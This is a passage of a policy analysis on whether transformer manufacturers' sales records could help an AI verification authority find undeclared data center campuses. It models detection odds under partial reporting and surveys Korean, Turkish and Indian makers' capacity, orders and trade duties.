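Transformer makers treat their order books as trade secrets, and some of their customers would object to disclosure, but neither obstacle is absolute. The companies that answered the trade commission's questionnaires gave it figures that it keeps out of its public reports, and an authority for AI could offer similar protection.

International inspectors might also check limited samples of transformer makers' sales records instead of complete records, as Scher and colleagues suggest for chip sales. Sampling suits chips, which sellers ship in the millions, but it would be a poor way to find a single campus, whose five main transformers may all be in one order. An inspector who read a random tenth of the orders would have a one in ten chance of finding that order. Samples are better for testing whether a maker's full report is honest.

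Jurisdiction is a harder problem. A government can compel makers on its own territory, and perhaps foreign makers that want to sell there, but it has little hold over other makers. Which makers a plausible regime would miss depends on the particular companies and countries. The draft treaty's whistleblower protections are a partial substitute. They cover suppliers and their employees, and void any confidentiality clause that would stop them from reporting an undeclared data center. An engineer at a transformer factory could use these protections, but they impose no duty on the company, and an engineer who has seen only a substation drawing may not know there is anything to report.

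### Supplier records in verification research

Researchers who study how to verify AI agreements have given suppliers' records a minor role. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six main layers of verification. Three are technical: security features in the chips, taps on the network between them, and sensors that measure properties such as their power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence work. Information from data center suppliers is in a separate list of 15 supplementary mechanisms, which are either highly limited in scope or clearly possible for a violator to get around even if they are implemented well.

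Transformer reports fit that classification on both counts, because they don't show what the chips compute and a buyer can avoid them if one capable maker doesn't report. But Baker and colleagues also argue that a weak mechanism can make a stronger one more effective. They give the example of a state that builds underwater to avoid satellites. It may have to hire one of the few companies with the relevant experience, whose staff could then disclose the project. Likewise, a buyer who avoids the reporting makers would have to deal with another company, whose employees could disclose the purchase.

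Scher and Thiergart argue more directly that an authority should track AI chips rather than data centers. First, small sites may matter and are hard to find, as in the example with 5,000 chips each. Second, chips are closer to what an agreement regulates. There are roughly 500 data centers above 10 MW, most data center power goes to work other than AI, and some sites run classified government networks that any state would be reluctant to open to inspectors. Third, the chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor.

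The first of these reasons barely applies to a gigawatt campus, which is hard to miss if nobody hides it. The other two count against tracking transformers even more than against tracking data centers in general, because every heavy user of electricity needs the same transformers and many more companies build them. Scher and Thiergart nevertheless favor monitoring data center construction as well as chips. They add that monitoring data centers alone may be enough where the situation is not very adversarial, as in domestic regulation. Transformer reports would also work best there, because a regulator can compel the makers to report and most buyers aren't hiding.

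Koopmanschap and Barten compared the policies in eight proposals, including Baker's, Wasil's and both of Scher's. Their table lists eight categories of ways to detect hidden capacity: satellites, aircraft, power consumption, geophysical signals, cyber and signals intelligence, whistleblowers, human intelligence, and monitoring where AI researchers work. None covers sales of power equipment, although elsewhere in the paper they mention sales records in general as a way to locate facilities.

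The omission is only weak evidence that the method is useless, because hardly anyone seems to have examined it. Wasil and colleagues proposed monitoring customs data and large payments for critical components, but they mainly meant AI chips. The forum post *AML for AI as a verification mechanism* sketches a system that would pool procurement, import, permit and electricity data, though its author calls the idea very raw. Work on the power equipment itself has had a different purpose. RAND's *Supply Chain, Energy, and AI Nexus* (2026) identifies the electrical equipment that AI data centers need, whether they use the grid or their own generators, and examines where shortages could hold them back.

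### Coverage and the chance of detection

Coverage, c, is the share of capable manufacturing capacity held by makers that report their sales. A buyer that doesn't care whether its purchase is reported will take any capable maker with an open slot. If each maker's chance of getting the order is proportional to its capacity, the order goes to a reporting maker with probability c.

A campus may need more than one maker, for example because it steps the voltage down twice or because no single factory can deliver everything in time. The authority misses the site only if every one of the k makers is outside the regime. If the buyer chooses them independently, this happens with probability (1 − c)ᵏ, and the chance that at least one order appears in the reports is

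P = 1 − (1 − c)ᵏ

| Coverage | One maker | Two makers | Three makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 91% | 97% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 75% | 88% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 51% | 66% |

Reducing coverage from 0.7 to 0.5 lowers the chance of detecting a buyer by 20 percentage points if the buyer uses one maker and by 16 if it uses two. A regime that covers half of manufacturing capacity is therefore still quite useful for detecting buyers who don't care whether their makers are covered.

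The figures in the columns for two and three makers are too high because a developer's choices of maker are not independent. For example, a developer that buys one transformer from a Chinese maker may well buy the next from another Chinese maker, and neither may report. Suppose that in half of cases the second maker has the same reporting status as the first, and that in the other half the choice is independent. At a coverage of 0.7, the chance that at least one of the two makers reports is then 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 91% ≈ 81%. If the two always had the same status, the chance would be 70%, the same as with one maker.

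The model also assumes that the other premises hold. Let a be the share of undeclared sites that buy transformers large enough to report, and b the chance that a report leads the authority to the right site and the right conclusion. The chance of finding a site whose buyer uses one maker is then a × c × b. If a is 0.9 and b is 0.8, which are illustrative guesses, a coverage (c) of 0.7 gives about 50%. Coverage is therefore an upper limit on the chance of detection in the one-maker case.

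### Evasive buyers

An evasive buyer chooses its supplier to avoid being reported. It resembles what cryptographers call a covert adversary. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) describes this as an actor that follows the rules only to the extent that others could catch it breaking them. The table above does not apply to this buyer. If one capable maker outside the regime will sell to it, the reports will miss the site, whether coverage is 0.5 or 0.9.

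The outside maker doesn't have to be large. A one-gigawatt campus needs about 1.5 GVA of transformers, which is 0.03% of the world's yearly capacity of 4,700 GVA. Most of that capacity is unsuitable for such a site, but even if only a twentieth were suitable, the campus would need less than 1% of the suitable capacity. A maker of average size, with a capacity of 18 GVA a year, could build the whole set with about a month's output if its factory could handle the rating and voltage.

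An evasive buyer's chance of success therefore depends mainly on how many outside makers would sell, and little on their combined share of capacity. Suppose n capable makers are outside the regime, and each would accept the order with probability w, independently of the others. The buyer fails only if all of them refuse, which has probability (1 − w)ⁿ. If w is 0.3, the buyer fails 70% of the time with one outside maker, 17% with five and 3% with ten. If ten small companies outside the regime held 5% of capacity between them, the regime's coverage would be 0.95, and it would catch nearly every indifferent buyer but almost no evasive ones. Diplomatic pressure on the outside makers would lower w, and could help more than signing up another large company that was never likely to sell to an evasive buyer.

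A buyer who evades monitoring by using outside makers may face long queues or makers with little experience at the top voltages, and a failed transformer could stop part of the site for years. If Carnegie's estimate of the cost of delay scaled with size, a year's wait would cost a gigawatt campus about $5 billion. That would matter to a company, but a government that wanted a secret site for military reasons might accept it.

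This considerably weakens the case for transformer reports, because the sites that other methods are likely to miss are mostly hidden deliberately. In the formula for monitoring value, a low d therefore tends to come with a low r. If half of the buyers behind undeclared sites were evasive and always found a seller, reports with a coverage of 0.7 would reveal at most 35% of the sites that used one maker.

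Older sales are a partial exception because buyers had no reason to avoid a reporting regime that didn't exist yet. Records of those sales should therefore include orders from owners who would be evasive today. Scher and colleagues propose collecting several past years of chip sales for much the same reason, including the chance that even classified government programs once bought through traceable channels. Large transformers last for decades, so a ten-year-old record may still point to a working substation. Such records would help an authority find the sites that exist when an agreement begins. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that the authority needs to search for hidden capacity only at that point if it can track all new chips afterwards.

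### Uses of incomplete reports

Reports from some makers would still let an authority check what site owners declare. Suppose a company declares a campus of 300 MW and the makers report delivering five 300 MVA transformers to it. At 1.5 MVA per megawatt, that equipment suits a site of about 1 GW. The company may have planned for growth, as Dominion did at Edsall, but the authority would know to ask about the difference. Other sources on these sites are not always reliable. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, compared satellite images with public statements about a data center in the United Arab Emirates and xAI's Colossus in Memphis. It found inconsistencies at both and concluded that nobody should rely only on official timelines, permits and company publications. A transformer maker is a separate company with different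 interests, so a site owner who wanted to understate a campus's size would need the maker to report matching figures.

Sales totals could be informative even without the buyers' names. An authority could add up the capacity sold into a country and compare it with the power plants, factories and data centers known to be under construction there. A single campus's order of 1.5 GVA would be too small to notice in the United States total, since it is less than 1% of the 175.8 GVA of units of 60 MVA and above that the country used in 2023. In a country that normally bought 5 GVA a year, the same order would be a 30% increase. The totals would also show how fast the data center industry is growing, if the same makers reported each year.

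Makers could report requests for quotes as well as sales. Buyers of large transformers usually approach several suppliers, so a buyer that asked reporting makers for a price would leave a record with them even if it ordered elsewhere. A careful buyer trying to evade monitoring would presumably avoid these makers, but one in a hurry might ask them for quotes, especially if its first choice could not deliver in time.

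The reports would also narrow the list of makers to watch. If 26 of 30 capable makers reported, intelligence agencies could concentrate on the other four. They could look for unusual shipments, compare the companies' published accounts with their known orders, or talk to former employees. Large transformers are hard to move unnoticed, and four companies are few enough for an agency to follow most of their deliveries.

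## Independent exporters in Korea and Turkey

A reporting regime limited to the three incumbents would miss every sale by an independent maker, meaning a company that no incumbent owns or controls. Independent makers differ widely in their American presence. HD Hyundai Electric of Korea leads the North American market for large power transformers and has had a factory in Alabama since 2011, while Astor of Turkey is still planning its first American factory. A U.S. authority could deal with HD Hyundai much as it would with Hitachi Energy, but it has far less power over Astor.

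### Korea's export growth

Korea's exports of substation equipment, including transformers, grew from $870 million in 2020 to $3.39 billion in 2025, or 31.2% a year. *Korea's power equipment exports double in past 5 years* (Nam, 2026) cites these figures from the Korea International Trade Association. Substation equipment accounted for just over half of the growth in Korea's power equipment exports.

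Much of the growth came from the United States. Korea's share of American substation equipment imports rose from 4.4% to 15.6% over the same five years, second only to Mexico's. Korean exports of all power equipment to the United States rose from $800 million to $3.4 billion. (This nearly equals the worldwide figure for substation equipment, but the match is a coincidence.)

The growth has continued in 2026. Korean exports of large transformers were worth $464 million in the third quarter, 54% more than a year earlier, according to customs data in 뉴스토마토's *미국서 불티나는 변압기…‘환율·납기’에 실적은 온도차* (2026). The United States bought 62% of these exports and accounted for about 70% of the increase.

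홍 (2026), in *중대형 변압기 수출 55% 급증⋯美 전력망 수요에 K전력기기 출하 확대*, reports that Korean exports of medium and large transformers were 55% higher in September than a year before, but that the total for the last twelve months, $2.36 billion, was only 16% higher than for the previous twelve. Prices in September were up by less than 1% on the year, so nearly all of that month's increase came from volume. The statistics don't break down the total by company, and 홍 warns that the category includes smaller products than the extra-high-voltage units Korean makers are known for.

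### HD Hyundai Electric

HD Hyundai Electric makes large transformers in Ulsan, Korea, and Montgomery, Alabama. Its order backlog reached $8.84 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 27% more than a year earlier, according to *HD현대일렉트릭 3분기 매출 역대 최대에도 수주는 두 자릿수 감소* (이, 2026). The backlog equals about 2.7 years of sales at that quarter's revenue of 1.18 trillion won. New orders fell 19% to $980 million, which the company attributes to an unusually strong first half.

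The company is expanding both factories. According to 이데일리's *유럽 내 데이터센터향 추가 수주 기회 확대 전망…매출 확대 2027년부터* (2026), it told analysts in October that new capacity in Ulsan would start up in November and add 40 to 50 power transformers a year. If those units averaged 200 MVA, they would total 8 to 10 GVA a year, enough for five or six gigawatt campuses. A second plant in Alabama should open in April 2027. Lee (2026) reports in *Power equipment makers race to expand US capacity amid AI boom* that it will raise the company's capacity for extra-high-voltage transformers by about half and allow it to build 765 kV units there. Because both projects belong to the same company, an authority would not have to approach any additional manufacturers.

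The Alabama factory already builds transformers for the voltages that AI campuses use. In July 2026, HD Hyundai Electric celebrated the factory's 1,000th extra-high-voltage transformer, a 500 kV unit for the utility Georgia Transmission, according to 임 (2026), in *HD현대일렉트릭 “미국서 1000번째 초고압변압기 생산⋯국내 최초”*. The factory has averaged about 67 a year since 2011. Korean makers often also use "extra-high voltage" for units below 345 kV, so the thousand probably include some lower-voltage transformers.

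North America provided 47.5% of HD Hyundai's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to *AI 데이터센터에 웃고 관세에 움직였다···K전력 3사 美 현지화* (고, 2026). *AI 데이터센터가 바꾼 수주 지도…변압기 이어 ‘배전기기’ 뜬다* (홍, 2026) reports that direct orders from data centers made up only 1.8% of the company's new orders in 2025 and 6.3% in 2026, and that the company expects more than 15% in 2027. The share of orders that serve data centers is probably higher, because utilities also buy transformers to supply them.

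### The July 2026 framework contract

In July 2026 HD Hyundai signed a framework contract with an unnamed global technology company to supply up to 1.12 trillion won ($837 million) of equipment for data centers under construction in North America, with deliveries until 2028. Lee divides the total into 567 billion won of power equipment and 554 billion won of distribution equipment, so the buyer gets the main transformers and much of the equipment downstream of them from one supplier.

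The power equipment is worth about $423 million. If all of it were large transformers at recent European prices of $30,000–35,000 per MVA, the order would total 12 to 14 GVA, enough for eight or nine gigawatt campuses. This estimate is probably too high, because the category can include other equipment and American prices may differ. But even at twice the price, the contract would supply four campuses. HD Hyundai's records on this one customer could therefore cover several of the world's largest AI sites.

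A framework contract sets terms and a maximum value, and the customer then places individual orders under it. HD Hyundai took only $980 million of orders from all its customers in the quarter when it signed its framework contract, so it probably counts the contract's value in stages. The manufacturer may not learn a site's location until the order for that site arrives. A reporting regime would therefore need to cover these later orders as well as the original contract, which may identify the buyer but not the sites.

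### Hyosung Heavy Industries

Hyosung makes transformers in Changwon, Korea, and Memphis, Tennessee. Its backlog is larger than HD Hyundai's and growing faster. 설 (2026) reports in *효성중공업, 3분기 영업익 2435억원⋯전년 대비 10.8%↑* that it reached 18.9 trillion won in the third quarter of 2026, up 71% in a year. This is about $13.3 billion at the exchange rate in HD Hyundai's results. New orders more than doubled to 3.23 trillion won, including transformer contracts with two large technology companies. Hyosung also sells circuit breakers and equipment that stabilizes grid voltage, so the backlog covers more than transformers.

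Lee (2026), in *Cho Hyun-joon positions Hyosung Heavy Industries for US power boom*, repeats Hyosung's claim to nearly half of the US market for 765 kV transformers and adds that the company has led this market since the early 2010s. The article does not give the number of units or the years that the share covers.

Hyosung says in Lim's *Hyosung scales up US factories for AI power boom* (2026) that its Memphis plant is still the only American one in this class. HD Hyundai's second Alabama plant, also Korean-owned, should join it in 2027. Korean makers probably lead partly because Korea's own grid has 765 kV lines, so they could gain experience at home before selling abroad.

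Hyosung has spent $300 million buying the Memphis plant and expanding it in three rounds. It plans to raise the plant's capacity by more than half by 2028, which it says will give the plant the largest capacity for such transformers in the United States. Hyosung's North American revenue rose by 87% to 716 billion won in the first half of 2026, according to 고. If the company's total revenue for the half-year, which includes a construction business, ran at the third quarter's rate, North America accounted for about a fifth of it.

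Hyosung also signed a long-term contract in August 2026 to supply transformers and reactors to AusNet, an Australian grid company, as 이데일리's *“전력소비 10년 새 51% 급증”…K전력기업, 호주시장 진출 ‘잰걸음’* (2026) reports. An American reporting rule could easily cover Hyosung's sales from Memphis, but there would be less legal basis for applying it to a transformer shipped from Changwon to Melbourne.

### LS Electric and Iljin Electric

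LS Electric builds its largest transformers in Busan and expanded its transformer capacity in December 2025. Its sales of extra-high-voltage transformers rose by 106% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Lee's article on American capacity. Lee also reports record quarterly North American revenue of around 500 billion won, or 27% of the total. 고 gives 1.43 trillion won for the first half of the year, an average of more than 700 billion a quarter, so the two figures must use different definitions.

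LS mainly sells technology companies the equipment that comes after the main transformers. It took about 1.2 trillion won of orders from them in the first half of 2026, compared with 800 billion in all of 2025. In October it won a contract for 38 kV switchgear and distribution transformers at a data center in Pennsylvania. A large campus steps its power down to about that voltage before dividing it among the buildings, so LS may know where a campus is even if another company built the large transformers. A regime that covered only units of 100 MVA and up would not collect this information.

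Iljin Electric gets less attention than the other three, but it was a significant exporter to the United States. When the U.S. Department of Commerce reviews import duties, it normally chooses the largest exporters to examine in detail. It chose HD Hyundai and Iljin for the year from August 2022 and again for the following year, according to its notice on the later review. A regime that added only Korea's three best-known makers could therefore miss a fourth that American buyers already accept.

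### American anti-dumping duties

An anti-dumping duty is a charge on imports that a foreign company sells below "normal value", which is usually the price it charges at home. The American duties on Korean transformers date from August 2012 and cover liquid-filled units with a top rating of 60 MVA or more. Importers pay a deposit at the maker's current rate when a transformer enters the country. The Commerce Department later reviews the sales and sets the final duty, which can take years. In April 2025, it finished its review of the period from August 2022 to July 2023.

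The rates vary a lot between companies. The first column below comes from the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Large Power Transformers from the Republic of Korea* (2025), except the entry for Hyosung, which the department had dropped from the review in an earlier notice (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2024). The second column gives preliminary rates from PolicyRisk's *Large Power Transformers From the Republic of Korea* (2026).

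| Maker | August 2022 to July 2023, final | August 2023 to July 2024, preliminary |
|---|---|---|
| HD Hyundai Electric | 0% | 0% |
| Iljin Electric | 16.87% | 0% |
| LS Electric | 16.87% | 16.87% |
| Hyosung Heavy Industries | No imports to review | 4.32% |

Korean makers without a rate of their own pay a 22% duty. The department did not examine LS individually in the first review and gave it Iljin's rate of 16.87%, which is therefore not evidence about LS's own prices. The department probably used the same figure for LS the next year. Some of that year's preliminary rates may have changed in the final decision, U.S. Department of Commerce (2026), which again found that Korean transformers had been sold below normal value.

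These duties are unlikely to deter a data center developer. Five 300 MVA transformers would cost $45–53 million at recent European prices, and a duty of 16.87% would add $8–9 million. If the Carnegie Endowment's estimate of the cost of delay scales with size, a gigawatt campus loses about $14 million for each day it opens late, which is more than the entire duty.

The duties seem likely to last. The U.S. International Trade Commission voted in August 2024 to keep them (USITC, 2024). The U.S. Department of Commerce had concluded in its review that, without the duties, Korean makers would probably sell at up to 29.04% below normal value. Domestic producers including Hitachi Energy's American company and Prolec-GE Waukesha took part in that review. Incumbents and Korean makers are therefore opponents in a long trade dispute, and both would want an AI authority to keep their sales records from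 each other.

### Alabama and Tennessee

고 presents the American factories as a way around the duties. This explanation is only partly convincing for HD Hyundai, which opened its Alabama factory the year before the duties began and is building the second plant after receiving a final duty rate of zero. A manufacturer with full order books has enough reason to expand in a country short of transformers, even without a duty.

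The explanation fits Hyosung better. It bought the Memphis plant in 2020, more than seven years after the duties took effect, and no Hyosung transformers subject to them entered the United States in the year from August 2022. Hyosung says it bought the plant because the American market was growing and the site had room for expansion. LS, despite its high duty rate, has put its American money elsewhere. It plans to invest $240 million by 2030, including in a switchgear plant in Utah and a campus in Bastrop, Texas, that will combine manufacturing, research and customer service.

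When Korean companies manufacture in the United States, the records an authority could use change. In that year, neither Korean export data nor American duty records would have included any large transformers from Hyosung, even though its Memphis factory was operating. As Korean companies build more in the United States, trade statistics will become a worse guide to their sales. But the American government can require a factory in Memphis to report its customers, which it cannot do as easily with one in Changwon.

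Manufacturers may also not know where their exports end up. The Commerce Department's instructions include a rule for transformers that HD Hyundai or Iljin sold without knowing that they were going to the United States. The wording is routine in duty cases, and it may seldom apply to transformers built for one particular substation. Still, a manufacturer could sell through a trading company or contractor, and its report would then list only that intermediary.

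### Whether the Korean makers are now dominant

HD Hyundai and Hyosung dominate the American market for the largest transformers. HD Hyundai had 25.7% of North American sales of units of 100 MVA and above in 2025, more than any incumbent. Hyosung has a comparable position at 765 kV. LS and Iljin are capable makers with American customers, but nothing suggests that either leads a large part of the market.

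Import figures understate this position. EEPower's *transformer supply chain woes persist as energy demand grows* also puts imports at 80% of American supply. If that is right, and Korea's 15.6% share of substation equipment imports applied to transformers, Korean imports would be only about 12% of American supply, less than half of HD Hyundai's share of the largest class alone. Part of the gap probably comes from the difference in categories, and part from output in Alabama, which import figures exclude.

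Worldwide, the incumbents remain larger. Hitachi Energy has committed more than $9 billion to expansion, including $1.5 billion for transformers, according to S&P Global. The transformer spending is five times what Hyosung has spent on Memphis. But HD Hyundai, Hyosung and LS had a combined backlog above 36 trillion won, or about $25 billion, in August, according to 이데일리's *AI 타고 우뚝 선 전력기기 3사…역대급 수주잔고에 하반기도 파란불* (2026). A backlog shows how much work a company has sold, but a long one can also mean that its factories are slow.

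Adding the Korean makers to a reporting regime would restore much of its coverage in North America. Suppose, for illustration, that the three incumbents have 30% of the market for large power transformers. A buyer who chose one maker without regard to reporting would then have a 30% chance of appearing in the reports, and a buyer who chose two makers independently would have a 51% chance. Adding HD Hyundai as a fourth member would raise those chances to 56% and 80%. Hyosung, LS and Iljin would add more, and a regime of seven companies would still be small enough to be practical.

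The gain is much smaller when buyers are evasive. Suppose 15 capable makers are outside the regime and each has a 30% chance of accepting a secretive order. An evasive buyer would then fail to find a seller only 0.5% of the time. If the four Korean makers joined, leaving 11 outside, the buyer would fail 2% of the time. Such a buyer probably wouldn't have approached these four anyway, because they have valuable American businesses to lose.

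The benefit is greatest at 765 kV, where few other makers compete, but most AI campuses need only 345 or 500 kV.

### Turkish makers

Astor has the best-documented American business among Turkey's independent makers. The Turkish news site Haberler (2026) reported that the company had a backlog of $1.93 billion in August 2026 and expected revenue of $1.1 billion for the year. The backlog equals about 1.8 years of sales, compared with 2.7 for HD Hyundai. Astor may therefore be able to offer earlier delivery, although a backlog's monetary value is a rough guide to the wait for a particular size of transformer.

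After expanding in Turkey, Astor intends to start a project in 2027 to build a factory in the United States. A new transformer factory usually takes two or three years to build and equip, so production there seems unlikely before 2029.

Astor can already build large power transformers for American customers. Haberler's *Astor Enerji, ABD için 90 milyon dolarlık güç transformatörü siparişi aldı* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company announced a $90 million US order for units of 100 to 228 MVA, to be delivered in batches during 2027. A gigawatt campus would need five of the 228 MVA units and a spare, totaling 1.37 GVA. At recent European prices, $90 million would buy 2.6 to 3 GVA, enough for about two such campuses. The buyer may want the transformers for something else, such as solar farms.

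The order does not show the highest voltage Astor can build for, because a 228 MVA transformer might connect to a grid at 138, 230 or 345 kV. Turkey's transmission grid runs at up to 400 kV, so a company that supplies its main substations must be able to build extra-high-voltage transformers. Unlike Korean makers, Turkish makers have no 765 kV lines at home on which to gain experience.

Some of Astor's American orders are for smaller units. *Astor’dan ABD’ye 35 transformatör için 33,5 milyon dolarlık sözleşme* (Ata, 2026) describes an order for 35 transformers at an average of just under $1 million each. At the same prices per MVA, they would average about 30 MVA. Astor planned the first deliveries for December 2026, two months after the announcement, which would be extremely fast for a large custom-built transformer. Transformers this small could supply a campus connected at 138 kV and still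 fall below a reporting threshold of 100 MVA.

Astor also signed contracts worth $33.8 million with two American companies in September, for delivery in 2027 and 2028 (Arel, 2026, *ASTOR’dan ABD’ye 33,8 milyon dolarlık güç transformatörü sözleşmesi*). The three sets of orders total $157 million over about five weeks, equal to 8% of the August backlog. That percentage is not an estimate of the US share, because the backlog may already have contained other American orders. The new orders are consistent with the company's expectation that American orders will speed up its growth (Haberler, 2026, *Astor Enerji*).

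Ata (2026), in *Transformatör tedarikinde 5 yıla varan bekleme*, lists BEST, Beta Enerji and EKOS along with Astor as transformer makers in Turkey, and notes that their product ranges differ. An authority would therefore need to check each company's transformer ratings and test facilities before treating it as a capable maker.

The same list includes Hitachi Energy Türkiye, which belongs to an incumbent and could come under a group-wide agreement. The same would apply to any other incumbent-owned plant in Turkey. Covering sales by Astor or BEST would require a separate agreement with each company or with the Turkish government.

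### Turkish and Korean sales to Europe

Europe's imports of Turkish power transformers have grown nearly eightfold since 2015, but the trade total includes both independent makers and incumbent-owned plants and does not by itself show the share of each. If incumbents' plants supplied half of the transformers, a monitoring regime limited to incumbents would already cover that half, and the growth would be much less of a problem than it appears. Turkey is also a main supplier to Africa, so its makers have an established alternative to both European and American customers.

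In a September 2026 analysis cited by Ata, the consultancy McKinsey expects unmet demand for power transformers in Europe and North America to reach about 1,689 GVA by 2030, more than a third of the world's yearly capacity. McKinsey names Turkey and Korea as countries whose manufacturers could respond by expanding for export. But the need for special materials, skilled workers, testing and customer approval limits how quickly new factories can deliver. Turkey also plans to spend $28 billion on its own transmission grid, so domestic buyers will compete for the same production slots.

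On September 25, 2026, the European Union began applying provisional import restrictions to grain-oriented electrical steel and parts made from it. Cores inside finished imported transformers now carry a duty of €1,140 per tonne, according to *EU, 완성 변압기까지 ‘관세 그물’…K전력기기 새 변수* (홍, 2026). A unit of a few hundred MVA might have a core of around 100 tonnes, so the duty would be €114,000, or a little over 1% of the transformer's price. Such measures normally apply regardless of the country of origin, so Turkish makers may have to pay as well.

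HD Hyundai says the duty has not changed its European delivery plans. Its European orders have fallen temporarily because stricter screening of grid connections delayed some projects, but it expects more orders for European data centers and higher sales from 2027.

### Korea and Turkey compared

The two leading Korean makers are several times larger than Astor and have a proven record at the highest American voltage.

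| | HD Hyundai Electric | Hyosung Heavy Industries | Astor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order backlog in 2026 | $8.8 billion | About $13.3 billion | $1.93 billion |
| Evidence of what it can build | 765 kV orders | 765 kV units in service | Order for units up to 228 MVA |
| North American business | 47.5% of revenue | About a fifth of revenue, including construction | $157 million of US orders in five weeks |
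| US plants for large transformers | One, and a second due in April 2027 | One | First steps planned for 2027 |

The exporters' dependence on American customers matters as much as their size. HD Hyundai would put nearly half of its revenue at risk if it refused to report to an American authority, or if it sold to a buyer the authority was trying to find. Hyosung has a smaller share at stake, but also a factory it cannot easily move. Astor could still leave the American market and keep most of its business. Leaving would be harder after building a factory there, which gives an authority a reason to seek an agreement while the company still needs permits and customers.

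For sites in the United States, a regime that included the Korean makers would therefore catch much of what a regime limited to the incumbents would miss. In other countries, an American authority could influence any of these companies mainly through the threat of lost business. A secretive buyer with a 400 kV connection in the Middle East or Africa could probably get a quote from a Turkish maker with little American business to lose.

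## Local and foreign-owned makers in India

The three foreign incumbents own transformer factories in India, and a group-wide reporting agreement with each could cover its Indian sales. Indian-owned makers such as CG Power would need their own agreements or an order from the Indian government. Foreign and Indian-owned makers are both expanding, so growth in India's total capacity is a poor guide to how many sales a reporting regime limited to the incumbents would miss.

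Indian companies state large sums in crore, a unit of 10 million. At 2026 exchange rates, Rs 1,000 crore is about $105–110 million. Most use a fiscal year that runs from April to March, so their fiscal 2026 ended in March 2026.

### Factories and their owners

GE Vernova's factory at Vadodara, in the western state of Gujarat, has built transformers and reactors for 765 kV lines since 2009. GE Vernova says the factory has supplied more than 700 of them within India. India's grid, like Korea's, uses this voltage, so makers can gain experience at home.

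Siemens Energy builds power transformers at Kalwa, near Mumbai. In 2023 it decided to spend $43 million to double capacity there, according to Transformer Technology's *Siemens Energy India to Invest $220 Million in New Transformer Facility* (2026). Hitachi Energy makes power, distribution and railway transformers in Gujarat. Toshiba of Japan, an independent maker, also has a transformer factory in India.

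The Indian-owned makers range from conglomerates to small specialists. CG Power, part of the Murugappa Group since November 2020, offers transformers of up to 1,500 MVA and 765 kV, according to its *CG breaks new ground with landmark ~₹900 Crore Power Transformers order* (2026). Transformers and Rectifiers (India), or TARIL, and Indo Tech Transformers are smaller. Bharat Heavy Electricals Limited (BHEL) also builds 765 kV transformers. Because the Indian government controls BHEL, it could probably obtain the company's sales records without a new law.

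### Capacity of the independent makers

In May 2026, CG Power could build 75,000 MVA of transformers a year, 65,000 at Bhopal and 10,000 at Gwalior, according to AlphaStreet's *CG Power and Industrial Solutions Ltd (CROMPGREAV) Q4 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). The company planned to open another plant in July or August and expand its capacity to 45,000 MVA by the end of the year. That would bring the total to 120,000 MVA, though management put it at about 110,000. Even the lower figure would be enough for more than seventy one-gigawatt campuses a year.

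CG's stated capacity of 75,000 MVA is probably overstated. Chief executive Amar Kaul told analysts that the company had only about 17,000 MVA a year earlier, but its sales of power equipment grew by just 43% in fiscal 2026. Part of the increase came from reorganizing work at Bhopal, where capacity rose from 40,000 to 65,000 MVA after CG brought in an efficiency consultant. Power Peak Digest reports that Rystad counted about 90 GVA of new capacity worldwide in 2025. CG's increase of 58 GVA would equal nearly two-thirds of that.

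TARIL's figures are easier to check because it publishes output as well as capacity. It built 33,763 MVA of transformers in fiscal 2026, 84% of its 40,000 MVA capacity, according to TARIL's *Q4 FY '26 Conference Call* (2026). Two years earlier it built 16,425 MVA, according to T&D India's *TARIL achieves highest-ever annual production in FY26* (2026). TARIL plans to reach 75,000 MVA by extending two plants in Gujarat. T&D India reports that the extension at Changodar adds 15,000 MVA and the one at Moraiya adds 22,000 MVA for extra-high-voltage units. An investor on the April call complained that the projects were about a year late. Management admitted to a one-quarter delay and blamed a long monsoon.

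On the same call, managing director Satyen Mamtora said that a factory designed for 400 kV transformers can also build 220 kV ones, but a 220 kV factory usually can't build 400 kV ones. Its cranes may be too weak, its roof too low, and its winding machines and test equipment too small.

Indo Tech has a capacity of 14,000 MVA and uses 80–90% of it. In June 2026, the company set a target of 50,000 MVA by March 2029, for transformers of up to 400 kV (Indo Tech Transformers, 2026). In a filing five weeks earlier, its target was 25,000 MVA (Indo Tech Transformers, 2026).

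Even some of the small companies could supply a large campus. Supreme Power Equipment (2026) says it can make about 9,000 MVA of transformers a year, in units of up to 200 MVA and 220 kV. Six of its largest units could carry the load of a gigawatt campus that connects to the grid at about 220 kV. Making those six and a spare would take Supreme about two months at full output.

### Planned growth by owner

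Hitachi Energy is building a factory for large power transformers at Karjan, near Vadodara, and expects to complete it in fiscal 2028. Power Peak Digest's *Hitachi Energy India to invest Rs 2,000 crore in Gujarat transformer plant* lists AI data centers among the intended uses. Transformer Technology's *Hitachi Energy to Expand Transformer Manufacturing in India with New Vadodara Facility* (2026) puts the cost at about $210 million. Neither source gives the plant's capacity.

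Siemens Energy's Indian company has approved Rs 2,060 crore for a plant that will add 30,000 MVA. Operations should begin between fiscal 2030 and 2032, according to Power Peak Digest's *Siemens Energy to invest Rs 2,060 crore in transformer facility* (2026). If Hitachi gets as much capacity per rupee as Siemens Energy, the Karjan plant will add about 29,000 MVA.

| Project | Type of owner | Added capacity (MVA a year) | Due |
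|---|---|---|---|
| CG Power, new plant | Independent | 45,000 | December 2026 |
| TARIL, Changodar and Moraiya | Independent | 35,000 | Fiscal 2027 |
| Hitachi Energy, Karjan | Incumbent | About 29,000, estimated from cost | Fiscal 2028 |
| Indo Tech | Independent | 36,000 | March 2029 |
| Siemens Energy, new plant | Incumbent | 30,000 | Fiscal 2030 to 2032 |

Independent makers account for 116,000 of the 175,000 MVA in the table, or 66%. They are also building sooner, so their share of the capacity due by March 2029 is 80%. GE Vernova's Indian company also has a Rs 1,000 crore expansion program. If it spent all of this on transformers at Siemens's cost per MVA, the independent share of the total would fall to 61%. Any expansion by BHEL or Toshiba would raise it again.

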